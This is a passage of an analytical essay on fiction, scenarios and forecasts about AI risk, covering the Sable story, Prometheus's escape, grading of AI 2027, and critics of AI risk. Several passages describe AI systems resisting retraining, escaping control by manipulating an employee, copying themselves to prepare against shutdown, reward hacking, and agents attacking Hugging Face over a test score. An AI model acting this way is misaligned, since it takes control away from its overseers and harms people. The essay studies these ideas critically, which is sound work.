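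*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, begins with a tale that fits Elgin's account. A secret group called the Omega Team builds an AI, Prometheus, and keeps it off the internet. The team gets rich by having Prometheus do online piecework and later make films. The team then sells the AI's inventions through other companies, sets up news channels, and ends up running the world. The tale exemplifies people gaining power through ordinary buying and selling, without a robot army. A reader could look for that pattern in the real world by asking, for instance, who would notice if a company's profits came from an AI it had never disclosed.

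All of the team's ventures succeed, but only because Tegmark decided they would. Later in the book he changes the story so that Prometheus escapes from the team, in one version by exploiting an employee's grief for his dead wife. This change separates the danger of people controlling a powerful AI from the danger of an AI that nobody controls.

Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote with Mara Garza about the rights of AI, also writes science fiction and co-edited *Philosophy through Science Fiction Stories* (2021). He sees no sharp line between a philosopher's one-paragraph example and a novel. A long story adds emotional and practical detail, and someone who accepts a principle in the abstract may reject it after imagining living by it.

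In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people spend years raising childlike digital beings. The company that made them closes, the virtual world they live in becomes obsolete, and their owners can't afford to move them to a new one. A short philosophical example about what we owe a conscious AI would probably assume that the AI is running. Chiang's readers notice that somebody would have to pay to keep it running, perhaps for decades. This concern applies outside the story, because real software becomes obsolete too. Readers' affection for the characters is a less reliable guide to what we owe an AI, since Chiang wrote them to be lovable.

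In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Gregory Currie accepts that we learn something from fiction, but he doubts that we learn as much as we think and asks for evidence of how much. Readers seldom check what they believe a novel has taught them, and novelists succeed by being absorbing, whether or not they are right. Currie also thinks a novel's richness makes it harder to use as a thought experiment, since readers can't easily tell which details their conclusions depend on.

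Currie's doubts are a useful test for the "Sable" chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A company called Galvanic leaves a new AI, Sable, working on hard mathematical problems. Sable realises that it will get more of what it wants if the company doesn't retrain it. It gets itself onto other computers, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease that makes the survivors depend on AI, and in the end everybody dies. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this path, but they think the ending is easier to predict than the route, just as a weak chess player can predict that he will lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him.

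A reader may finish these chapters feeling strongly that they understand how an AI could win. Currie's question is what they have learned. Perhaps they can now name a weak point, such as a powerful new system running for hours without close supervision, and check whether real companies allow this. If they have only the feeling, it may have come from the quality of the writing.

The Sable story answers people who doubt that software without a body could cause physical harm at all, because a single physically possible route counts against that doubt. But one route doesn't show that everyone would die. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares need the claim that a superintelligence would still find a way after people had blocked every route they could think of, and this claim isn't in the plot.

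### When the author picks the examples

Yudkowsky's "On Fleshling Safety" (2025) imitates Stanisław Lem's tales about two robot inventors. Its robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about whether the soft creatures on a distant planet, which turns out to be very like Earth, could ever become dangerous. Trapaucius is confident they couldn't, but Klurl keeps suggesting ways they might. When introducing the piece, Yudkowsky said it was best read as non-fiction in the form of a fictional dialogue.

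One reader complained that this was cheating, because Klurl's examples match what the robots later find, which makes him seem far more perceptive than his arguments justify. A defender replied that the examples are real facts about Earth, and that Klurl says several times that he can't predict so precisely. The critic answered with a story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery. Both events happen in real life, but the author invented the connection between them.

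The critic is right that real examples don't make a story fair. Human history gives Klurl's argument some support, because natural selection favoured leaving descendants and people still invented contraception. But this is only one case, and Yudkowsky knew how it had turned out when he wrote Klurl's lines.

The defender also pointed out that nobody would object to a story in which someone takes a woodworking class and then builds a table, because this is what usually happens. Whether Yudkowsky's plot is fair therefore depends on how often such creatures would become dangerous, which is what the robots are arguing about. Yudkowsky could have made the story fairer by sending the robots to several planets. He could also have let most of Klurl's guesses be wrong, since Trapaucius would still have been overconfident.

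A story can also persuade people through their feelings. The post *Learning from counterfactuals* argues that a reader's emotional reaction to fiction is real even though the events are not, so the reaction can teach readers about themselves. A commenter warned that an author who wants support for a policy could write a novel in which it leads to a result readers love. Readers may then favour the policy, although only the novel connects it with that result. The commenter called this "fictional causality".

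*Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film that Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute in 2017, is a good test case. In the film, unknown attackers use swarms of tiny drones against politicians and students. The drones recognise people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technology already exists in separate pieces and that there is still time to prevent this future.

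The defence analyst Paul Scharre replied in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017). He agreed that small armed drones were a real problem but thought the film's plot depended on governments mass-producing them to kill civilians, terrorists getting large numbers of them, and nobody developing a good defence. Russell and three colleagues published a response disputing this.

Viewers can judge well from their horror whether they want such massacres to happen, but not whether a treaty would prevent any. The attackers in the film might ignore a ban, though a ban could stop the mass production they rely on. Evidence about a treaty's likely effect would have to come from elsewhere, such as the record of earlier treaties on chemical weapons and landmines.

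### The demand for detail

People who warn about AI often write stories because someone has asked them how the disaster would happen. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes the resulting impasse. Sceptics complain that the supposed dangers sound like bad science fiction, and understandably ask for detailed, plausible scenarios. Those who fear the dangers are reluctant to plan a catastrophe, and they expect a superintelligence to see possibilities that they can't. If they supply details anyway, each one makes the scenario less probable and makes it sound even more like fiction.

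Nielsen lists three "persuasion paradoxes". If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A strong enough argument would probably make people act and so prevent the disaster. The most direct way to convince people is to describe a concrete path to extinction, but most people sensibly hesitate to develop or share one. He contrasts this with the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, who went to President Roosevelt with detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and how this would lead to an explosion.

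The three paradoxes explain why there might be little detailed evidence even if the danger is real. But they don't make the danger more likely, because someone with a mistaken theory about superintelligence could cite them too.

Szilard's example suggests a solution, though. His details concerned uranium and neutrons, which physicists could test in a laboratory before anyone had built a bomb, and he didn't have to narrate a nuclear war. Someone writing about AI can likewise be specific about the early, harmless steps of a scenario and much vaguer about the end.

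### Marking a scenario

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is the best-known attempt to do this. It is a *scenario*, a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, written to inform a judgement. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that take over more and more of its own research, and their abilities increase rapidly during 2027. The story has two endings. OpenBrain keeps racing in one, and the AI exterminates humanity in 2030, while in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

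Kokotajlo had written a similar account in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. This praise isn't independent, since the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

The exact dates made some readers trust the new scenario less. 一色 (2026), the editor of a Japanese technology site, recalls in the commentary *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that it seemed close to fortune-telling, and more like fiction than a forecast, because it named a particular year. He recommends using such work for thought experiments. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction", according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). But the dates also allow readers to check the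 scenario against events. If Kokotajlo had written only that AI would improve enormously before long, no result in 2025 could have counted against him.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the AI Futures Project's own predictions for 2025. It gives each quantitative prediction a multiplier for the pace of progress, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The table compares some of the predictions with what happened. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI systems fix bugs in real software.

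| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench prediction was the most clearly wrong. It was for a gain of 13 points over the best score at the time, 72 per cent, but the actual gain was 2.5 points.

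They concluded that overall progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They grouped 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories in several ways, which gave results between 58 and 66 per cent. Without the categories, the mean would have been 75 per cent and the median 84. They preferred the categories because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they considered a less useful sign of progress than what AI systems can do.

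The choice of weighting can matter a lot. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace and the other eight run at half pace. The average of all 15 is then 73 per cent. If the predictions fall into five categories, one of which is computing power, the average of the categories is only 60 per cent. There was a sensible reason for the choice made here, but anyone who scores a forecast should settle the weighting before the results come in.

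The authors also used the 65 per cent figure to adjust their dates. In the scenario, very rapid progress lasts from the start to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they preferred a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### The trouble with marking your own work

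The forecasters had to make several judgements that could have gone either way. For example, they had published a graph with an error, so progress on the length of coding tasks AI can complete was either slightly ahead of their forecast (1.04) or well behind it (0.66), depending on which version of the forecast they used.

*Uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, was also hard to grade. AI Futures Project explained to a commenter that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Suppose AI Futures Project had put uplift at 10 per cent in early 2025 and predicted 20 per cent by the end of the year. If it later decided that uplift had really gone from zero to 10, the rise would match the prediction, but a comparison with the original estimate would show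 no progress. One of the graders confirmed on the blog Second Thoughts that uplift got a low mark mostly for this reason.

The forecasters graded their qualitative predictions even more loosely. They judged most of them to be on pace, often in phrases such as "seems fairly accurate", and admitted that one long passage was already true when they wrote it. They had also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots turned on users unprompted. They listed one possible counterexample, in which a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", but couldn't decide how much it should count because users had partly provoked it.

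The forecasters graded their own predictions, but the result still has some value because they published a spreadsheet that lets others check the calculation, and they reported an unflattering total. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review, found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true about a month late. The forecast was made in April, so events moved at roughly 80 per cent of the predicted pace, though predictions a few months ahead are the easiest to get right.

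It also helps to compare *AI 2027* with other forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, when the real figure was 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. *AI 2027* made a similar error on SWE-bench and did much better on revenue, though it forecast only one company's. The AI Futures Project helped to write this comparison too.

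A more serious limitation is that the grades measure how fast AI is progressing, while the scenario is famous for the ending in which humanity goes extinct. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that one can strictly grade predictions about test scores and revenue, but not a claim that a model has the right goals. OpenBrain's revenue in 2025 would be much the same whether its later models turned out loyal or murderous. So even if real revenue matches the scenario, we learn almost nothing about which ending is more likely.

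### What happened after the marking

The scenario's authors changed their forecasts considerably in the year after its predictions for 2025 came due. 一色 reports that a model they released in December 2025 gave 2031 as a representative date for AI that could write software almost unaided and 2034 for superintelligence. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, expected faster progress, and Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts slightly earlier again.

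The biggest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They therefore see progress as much faster than they did before, but they haven't updated the 65 per cent figure, which combined many measures from 2025.

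The new estimate is also harder to check than a test score, because outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce it, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. METR also would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and a true value near the bottom of that range could remove the five-month lead.

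Other people who follow AI closely disagree about what to conclude. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that we should expect faster progress but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027 and against plans that assume they won't.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter in real research than in tests. The length of real task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implies. The scenario can therefore look early or late depending on the measure. But it could still be proved wrong in the next year or two, which is not true of most stories about AI.

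### Conditions for using a story

These cases suggest some conditions that anyone who takes a hypothesis about AI from a story should meet.

1. Find separate support for whatever the plot supplies free of charge. Someone who uses Bostrom's sparrows needs a reason to expect conflict with machines that has nothing to do with what owls eat.
2. Change the plot and see whether the conclusion survives. Tegmark did this when he let Prometheus escape, but Yudkowsky sent his robots to only one planet.
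3. Claim no more than one example can show. Sable's route to power is an answer to people who think that no such route exists, but it can't show that disaster is probable.
4. Keep feelings about an outcome apart from beliefs about its causes. A viewer of *Slaughterbots* who wants a treaty should be able to explain how it would stop the attackers.
5. Put dates and numbers on the early steps of a forecast, decide in advance how to weigh them, and let someone else do the marking. The authors of *AI 2027* supplied the dates and numbers, but they chose the weights and did the main marking themselves.
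6. Compare the hypothesis with others that no film has made familiar before spending much time on it. The reader who learned from the T-1000 would still have needed to ask which real systems pursue goals that efficiently, and what else could go wrong with the ones that don't.

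## The charge that AI risk is untestable science fiction

A writer could meet all six conditions and still hear that AI risk is science fiction. Some critics mean that nobody can test the claims, and others mean that believers got their outlook from novels. Still others treat the label as a refutation in itself. Defenders often answer a different complaint from the one the critic made.

### What anyone could test

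In a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), Maciej Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". He distrusted anyone who follows a long chain of abstract reasoning to a preposterous conclusion and feels sure of it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar complaint in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", where he asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

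Cegłowski limited his claim to the technology of 2016, and part of it is now out of date. The argument for AI risk also contains several claims, some much easier to test than others.

| Claim | Can anyone test it? | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up the design of better AI | Yes, roughly, by 2026 | The pace of research at AI companies |
| Systems chase a score in ways their makers didn't intend | Yes, by 2026 | Rates of cheating in tests |
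| The speed-up feeds on itself | In principle | Whether it keeps growing without more staff or chips |
| More capable systems are harder to correct | In principle | The same test on one model after another |
| Safety methods for weaker systems also work on stronger ones | In principle, one generation at a time | How often old methods fail on new models |
| People could not regain control from a machine far beyond them | Only by building one | None that is direct |
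| The loss of control would be permanent | Only by its happening | None that is direct |

Andreessen's questions can be answered for the claims near the top. One hypothesis is that models trained to get high scores will cheat more, which is known as reward hacking, as they become more capable, unless developers act to prevent it. The hypothesis would be wrong if cheating became rarer with each more capable generation and developers had changed nothing else. The evidence so far is mixed, because reward hacking is common but its rate varies widely between companies.

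Andreessen asks for falsification, but most evidence only makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Suppose one theory gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will have doubled the pace of AI research by a certain date, and a rival theory gives 20 per cent. Someone who starts out undecided between them should give the first theory a 75 per cent probability if the doubling happens (0.6 ÷ 0.8) and 33 per cent if it doesn't (0.4 ÷ 1.2). This test works only if the theory's supporters commit to the 60 per cent figure beforehand. If they would have counted any result as equally good support for their theory, Andreessen's objection to it holds.

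Sceptics have made testable claims too. Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would have to talk people into doing what it wanted, and that superior intelligence might not help. He said Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the internet without having to persuade anybody, so an AI without a body can do more than he suggested. His example of Australia's emus has held up better. In the 1930s soldiers with machine guns tried to wipe out the emus that were troubling farmers, but the emus scattered and survived. Greater intelligence does not guarantee winning, and evidence is needed to judge how much it helps in a given contest.

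The computer scientist Michael Littman raised a related objection, that studying the safety of a machine nobody understands yet is like designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that safety researchers have already published a great deal. That is a poor answer, since people can publish plenty about something nobody can test. Their better reply is that AI systems already act in the world, so people can study safety as the systems develop. But the survey sorts sceptics by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that they are mistaken.

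The last two claims in the table still can't be tested directly. Cegłowski's talk opens with an example of how people can assess such claims. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts, and the physicists needed to know whether this reaction could sustain itself. They couldn't find out by experiment, so they did the calculations and found a satisfactory margin of safety. According to Cegłowski, they trusted the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood.

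No comparable laws exist for AI. Cegłowski thinks our understanding of the mind is about as advanced as alchemy was in the seventeenth century. If he is right, nobody can calculate a margin of safety for a superintelligence, just as nobody can calculate that it would destroy us. If the physicists had been unable to calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite, few people would have told them to go ahead because the idea was untestable.

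Not every imaginable disaster should stop a technology. The physicists had a reason to check because they knew of a reaction that releases energy. For AI, the reason has to come from the testable claims. If AI had no effect on the pace of AI research, and models reliably did what their developers intended, the untestable claims would deserve much less attention.

### Self-improvement, from stories to measurements

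AI companies now try to measure how much their own systems help design better ones, an idea that in Good's day belonged mostly to science fiction. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The same month, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was higher, at about twice the past rate, but very uncertain. The change between September and November may be real or may come from different methods.

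Even if METR is right, an acceleration in research differs from an explosion, in which the pace keeps rising. If AI permanently doubles the speed of research at one laboratory, that laboratory does eight years' work at the old pace in four years. At a second laboratory, the pace starts at the old rate and doubles every year, so four years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8, or 15 years' work. After only two years, though, the second laboratory has done three years' work and the first has done four. An observer who compared only the totals at that point would wrongly conclude that the first laboratory was the greater concern. The warning sign is a pace that keeps rising when the company isn't also adding researchers and chips.

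Cunningham and colleagues' finding is closer to what one needs to know. In the model Yudkowsky described to Horgan, it means that *k*, the size of each improvement relative to the one before, is still below 1. If *k* stays at 0.5, the total gain is twice the first improvement, but at 0.9 it is ten times the first, and at 0.99 a hundred times. So "not yet self-sustaining" could describe a modest boost or an enormous one, and *k* may also change as systems improve.

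Cegłowski doubted that self-improvement would work. He can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon ever. He argued that brains are too interconnected for that, and that artificial networks may be as well. He also pointed out that AI was advancing because developers trained fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data. He saw no way to improve a trained network by repeatedly adjusting it, other than retraining it on more data.

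These are good objections to the idea of a machine that edits its own mind within days. They matter less if the machine works the way a human researcher does, by writing code, running experiments and helping to train a successor, because it then doesn't have to modify itself while running. METR tried to measure this process at Anthropic.

Another of Cegłowski's objections, that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation as much as to a single mind, applies to both versions. He argued that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. An AI that designs its successor likewise depends on factories, power stations and people to run them. This dependence may keep *k* below 1 for a long time, and researchers can check whether it does by looking at where AI projects lose time.

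Self-improvement was once a plot device, but people now estimate its strength, so the charge that it is untestable no longer holds. The first estimates were poor. The evidence could still show that each improvement in AI does little to speed up the next, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect superintelligence soon.

### What believers have read

Cegłowski thought that even someone persuaded by the arguments about AI risk should hesitate because of the people who make them. He imagined strangers in funny robes who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour they have an answer to everything, which makes them convincing on what he called the inside view. On the outside view, they are probably a cult, since they live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

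He had a respectable reason for preferring the outside view. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, once described reading crackpot histories as a young man. Each convinced him until he read the rebuttal, which convinced him too. Since the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that feeling convinced was a poor guide to the truth. Anyone who has had that experience may reasonably distrust a brilliant argument that the world is about to end.

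Cegłowski then listed what he took to be the signs of a religion. The believers, he said, expect an all-powerful, all-knowing being that will be either benevolent or diabolical, and they say that time is short and that they need money. They believe that a few lone heroes must save the universe by thinking cleverly. He thought this belief had produced an industry full of rich men who think they are Batman. He also counted four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal, including one in which it rebuilds the dead from other people's memories.

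The outside view of AI risk depends on which groups one compares the believers with. Groups that announced the end of the world have a dreadful record, but anyone who checks that record has survived every prediction in it, so it could not contain a success. One could also compare the believers with scientists who worried about their own inventions. The physicists at Los Alamos were a small group of very clever people who discussed whether they might ignite the atmosphere, and they were right to do the calculation even though the danger turned out not to exist.

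Other critics trace the outlook to its sources. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker attacks the futures that technology billionaires promise, including superintelligent AI and colonies in space. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that the pursuit of human-level AI grew out of related ideologies, such as transhumanism, and that these descend from eugenics. If they are right about the history, that is a good reason to examine whose welfare these ideologies leave out. But a machine's behaviour depends on how people build and train it, regardless of where their ideas came from.

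*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) makes the most useful version of this criticism, arguing that science fiction can "sweeten" certain ideas for scientists and engineers, who then favour them over alternatives regardless of validity. That would explain why people study some dangers and ignore others, and the origin of an idea matters most when it affects this choice. Supporting the claim would require showing which alternatives researchers overlooked. As an example, Grba says that scholars of existential risk prefer speculating about AI to studying calamities for which there are plenty of data.

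Grba's criticism of Bostrom is weaker because it targets a claim Bostrom doesn't make. Bostrom argues that a machine seeks power as a means to whatever goal it already has. Grba sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue one goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose on its own, but the idea of a machine seeking domination for its own sake comes from films.

Some of the newest critics say that the people building AI misread science fiction. In *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, Kane interviewed the historian Jill Lepore about *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026. Lepore's "artificial state" is a society in which machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent. She calls it both a fantasy and something that companies are now building. She says science fiction nearly always presents it as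 a nightmare. Her favourite example is E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people hardly leave their rooms because a machine supplies everything they need, and they die when it breaks down.

Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that the industry misreads its dystopias. He asks why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alluded to the film *Her* when introducing a new model, and why researchers joke nervously about building Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He also points to a contradiction in the companies' claims that AI is terribly dangerous and that they must be the ones to build it as fast as possible. This is a fair criticism of the companies' conduct, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because someone can describe a danger accurately and still rush towards it for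 selfish reasons.

Lepore and Finn also use fiction to make a point that the films usually skip. Lepore asks how the machines got so much power and who gave it to them. In Forster's story, people are in danger only because they can no longer manage without the machine, which has no plan and no enemies. That is a hypothesis about dependence, and a researcher could begin to test it by asking which services would fail if an AI system stopped working tomorrow.

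If the dispute were mainly between rival faiths, we would expect the two sides to hold different values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments by different speakers, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of them.

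The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can help answer both questions, though perhaps not in time.

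This is weak evidence against the idea that the dispute is religious. But Koçak and her co-authors studied only what the speakers said, and they note that the speakers' private reasons may differ. Someone who got his fear from a novel could later learn to defend it with forecasts. The study also covers only guests on one podcast, which tends to discuss science and technology.

### Musk and the Culture

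Optimists about AI borrow from fiction as much as anyone. The best-documented case is Elon Musk, whose companies build AI systems, robots and rockets. The future he favours resembles the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent machines called Minds run a civilisation in which nobody needs to work and there is little need for laws.

Musk has acknowledged Iain M. Banks's influence more than once. Carroll's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* quotes a June 2018 post in which Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Musk has also named several SpaceX craft after Banks's spaceships. Language Log's *The future of AI* reports that he told a conference in 2024 that AI would probably bring about Banks's kind of "space socialism". In a July 2026 interview, according to Ferguson's *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet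 Was Wrong* (2026), Musk acknowledged that his ideas about the effects of AI came directly from Banks.

In that interview, reported in The Economist's *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, Musk predicted that AI may surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years and that robots will help make money meaningless within ten. He also predicted that work will be optional, and compared it to gardening, which people do for pleasure although they could buy their vegetables in a shop.

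Without Banks, Musk's forecast consists of several claims.

1. AI will soon do nearly everything better than people.
2. Robots will then produce more than people can consume.
3. The goods will reach everyone.
4. The machines will go on treating people well.

The second claim is at least partly a matter of arithmetic. The world's output would have to grow by about 26 per cent a year to increase tenfold in ten years, compared with roughly 3 per cent now. Even then, some things would stay scarce, such as beachfront land, however many houses robots could build.

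Banks simply gave his Culture the last two. To achieve them, Musk suggests that governments could send people cheques and leading laboratories could inspect one another's models before release. These measures would need to work in a world of competing companies and states, and the novels can't show that they would. Ferguson regards machines that share our priorities as one of the Culture's central assumptions and thinks it very unlikely. He also doubts Banks's predictions because of Banks's politics, including his socialism and Scottish nationalism. That part of the argument is a genetic fallacy, because Banks's politics have no effect on what a robot can produce.

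Readers of the same novels have also reached opposite conclusions. Vice's *Why Are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Reading Utopian Sci Fi* describes a time when both men were reading Banks. Zuckerberg saw AI as an opportunity, while Musk feared that a superintelligence might keep people "like a pet labrador if we're lucky". In 2026 Musk told The Economist that he could go from exhilaration to terror in a single day but had decided to "look on the bright side", which the magazine noted was good for his business. If the same books can accompany hope, fear or both, a person's reading explains little about which conclusion they reach. It may explain why these readers all picture a future run by a few enormous minds.

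Cegłowski's remedy was better science fiction. He recommended Stanisław Lem and the Strugatsky brothers, who had lived through war and under totalitarian governments and so, he thought, understood the limits of utopias. This remedy is reasonable if stories mostly influence which possibilities people think of. But Lem's readers don't all agree with Cegłowski. Yudkowsky imitated Lem in 2025 to warn against overconfidence about AI.

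Cegłowski also sometimes argued from fiction. To show that a complex mind would have complex motives, he described a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that despairs when it learns that its purpose is to pass butter. His only other evidence was a brilliant former roommate who did little but play *World of Warcraft*. He also used the castaways of the television show *Gilligan's Island* to introduce his point about the stranded chip designers, but that point is just as strong without them.

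### "Science fiction" as an answer

Some people dismiss AI risk without examining it, for no other reason than that it sounds like science fiction. But sounding like science fiction doesn't show whether an idea is true. Before 1957, space travel and travel to the past both sounded like science fiction, and only space travel has since happened. Most science fiction plots never come true, which is a good reason to doubt any detailed plot, but a much weaker reason to doubt a general claim, such as that people may lose control of a machine they don't understand.

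The label also encourages critics to refute the plots of films, which Eden separates from the hypotheses that researchers defend. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, which makes no sense because feeding people would take far more energy than they produced. Pointing this out refutes the film but not the argument for AI risk, which doesn't assume that machines would want our electricity or hate us. The attack on Hugging Face, which was mostly about a test score, is closer to the indifference that Eden describes than to a robot uprising.

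Eden's line is not always easy to draw. He treats rejecting the robot uprising as a mark of a careful writer, then reports that nearly all careful writers reject it. He also grants that some science fiction has contributed a lot to understanding AI's risks. Critics and defenders therefore can't judge an idea by whether it appears in a film or whether a philosopher has restated it without the film.

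Better objections give reasons that a defender can examine. Swoboda and colleagues set out three popular objections as formal arguments and found all three inadequate, though one of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

One objection is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention isn't a fixed quantity. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. So talk of extinction didn't stop all action on present problems, though we can't tell from one state's laws how much more people would have done without it. Even if the distraction were large, that would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but it wouldn't make the risk any smaller.

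Another objection is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or short-sighted, so working on those faults is enough. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every technological accident is attributed to human weakness, the claim is true but useless. To know which weaknesses matter most, we would still have to study how the worst accidents could happen.

The third objection is that people will have many chances to intervene. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn it off, though he has since become more worried. Swoboda and colleagues think the best chance comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. They argue that once built, it could hack its way into weapons systems, make money on financial markets, copy itself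 and prepare for any attempt to shut it down.

The complaint about testing has force here. Swoboda and colleagues use the definition of a superintelligence to dismiss each obstacle that a critic proposes. But being better than people at hacking doesn't make a machine able to break into every system, just as being better at chess may not save a player who has already lost his queen. If no obstacle could count against the machine, it wins by definition. A defender can avoid this problem by saying what skills and resources a particular step would take, and by accepting that some obstacles may hold. Pinker and Schmidt have a similar problem, because they assume that people would recognise the danger in time. OpenAI went on training its message-passing models for over two months, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

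In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed AI risk's association with science fiction among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely, since people might take the danger less seriously than it deserves. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed AI as a threat to human existence explicitly and at length. They suggested several reasons for this, including that the idea first became popular as a science-fiction trope and that sensational press coverage put some academics off.

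If Critch and Krueger are right, researchers who fear ridicule avoid the subject and publish little on it, and critics can then cite the lack of serious research as a reason to dismiss it. Critch and Krueger didn't measure how many researchers the association with science fiction had deterred, so this remains a plausible guess. They also worried that if people raise too many fears that later look unreasonable, listeners will stop paying attention. They proposed finding out whether AI researchers feel able to say honestly, to one another and in public, what they expect from AI.

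## Stories about AI in the training data of AI systems

Companies train language models on text that includes novels about AI, summaries of films about AI, and researchers' warnings about it. A story might therefore affect a model without first changing anyone's mind. Some researchers suspect that stories about murderous computers have taught real systems to misbehave, and two teams published experiments on this in 2026.

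### Continuing the plot

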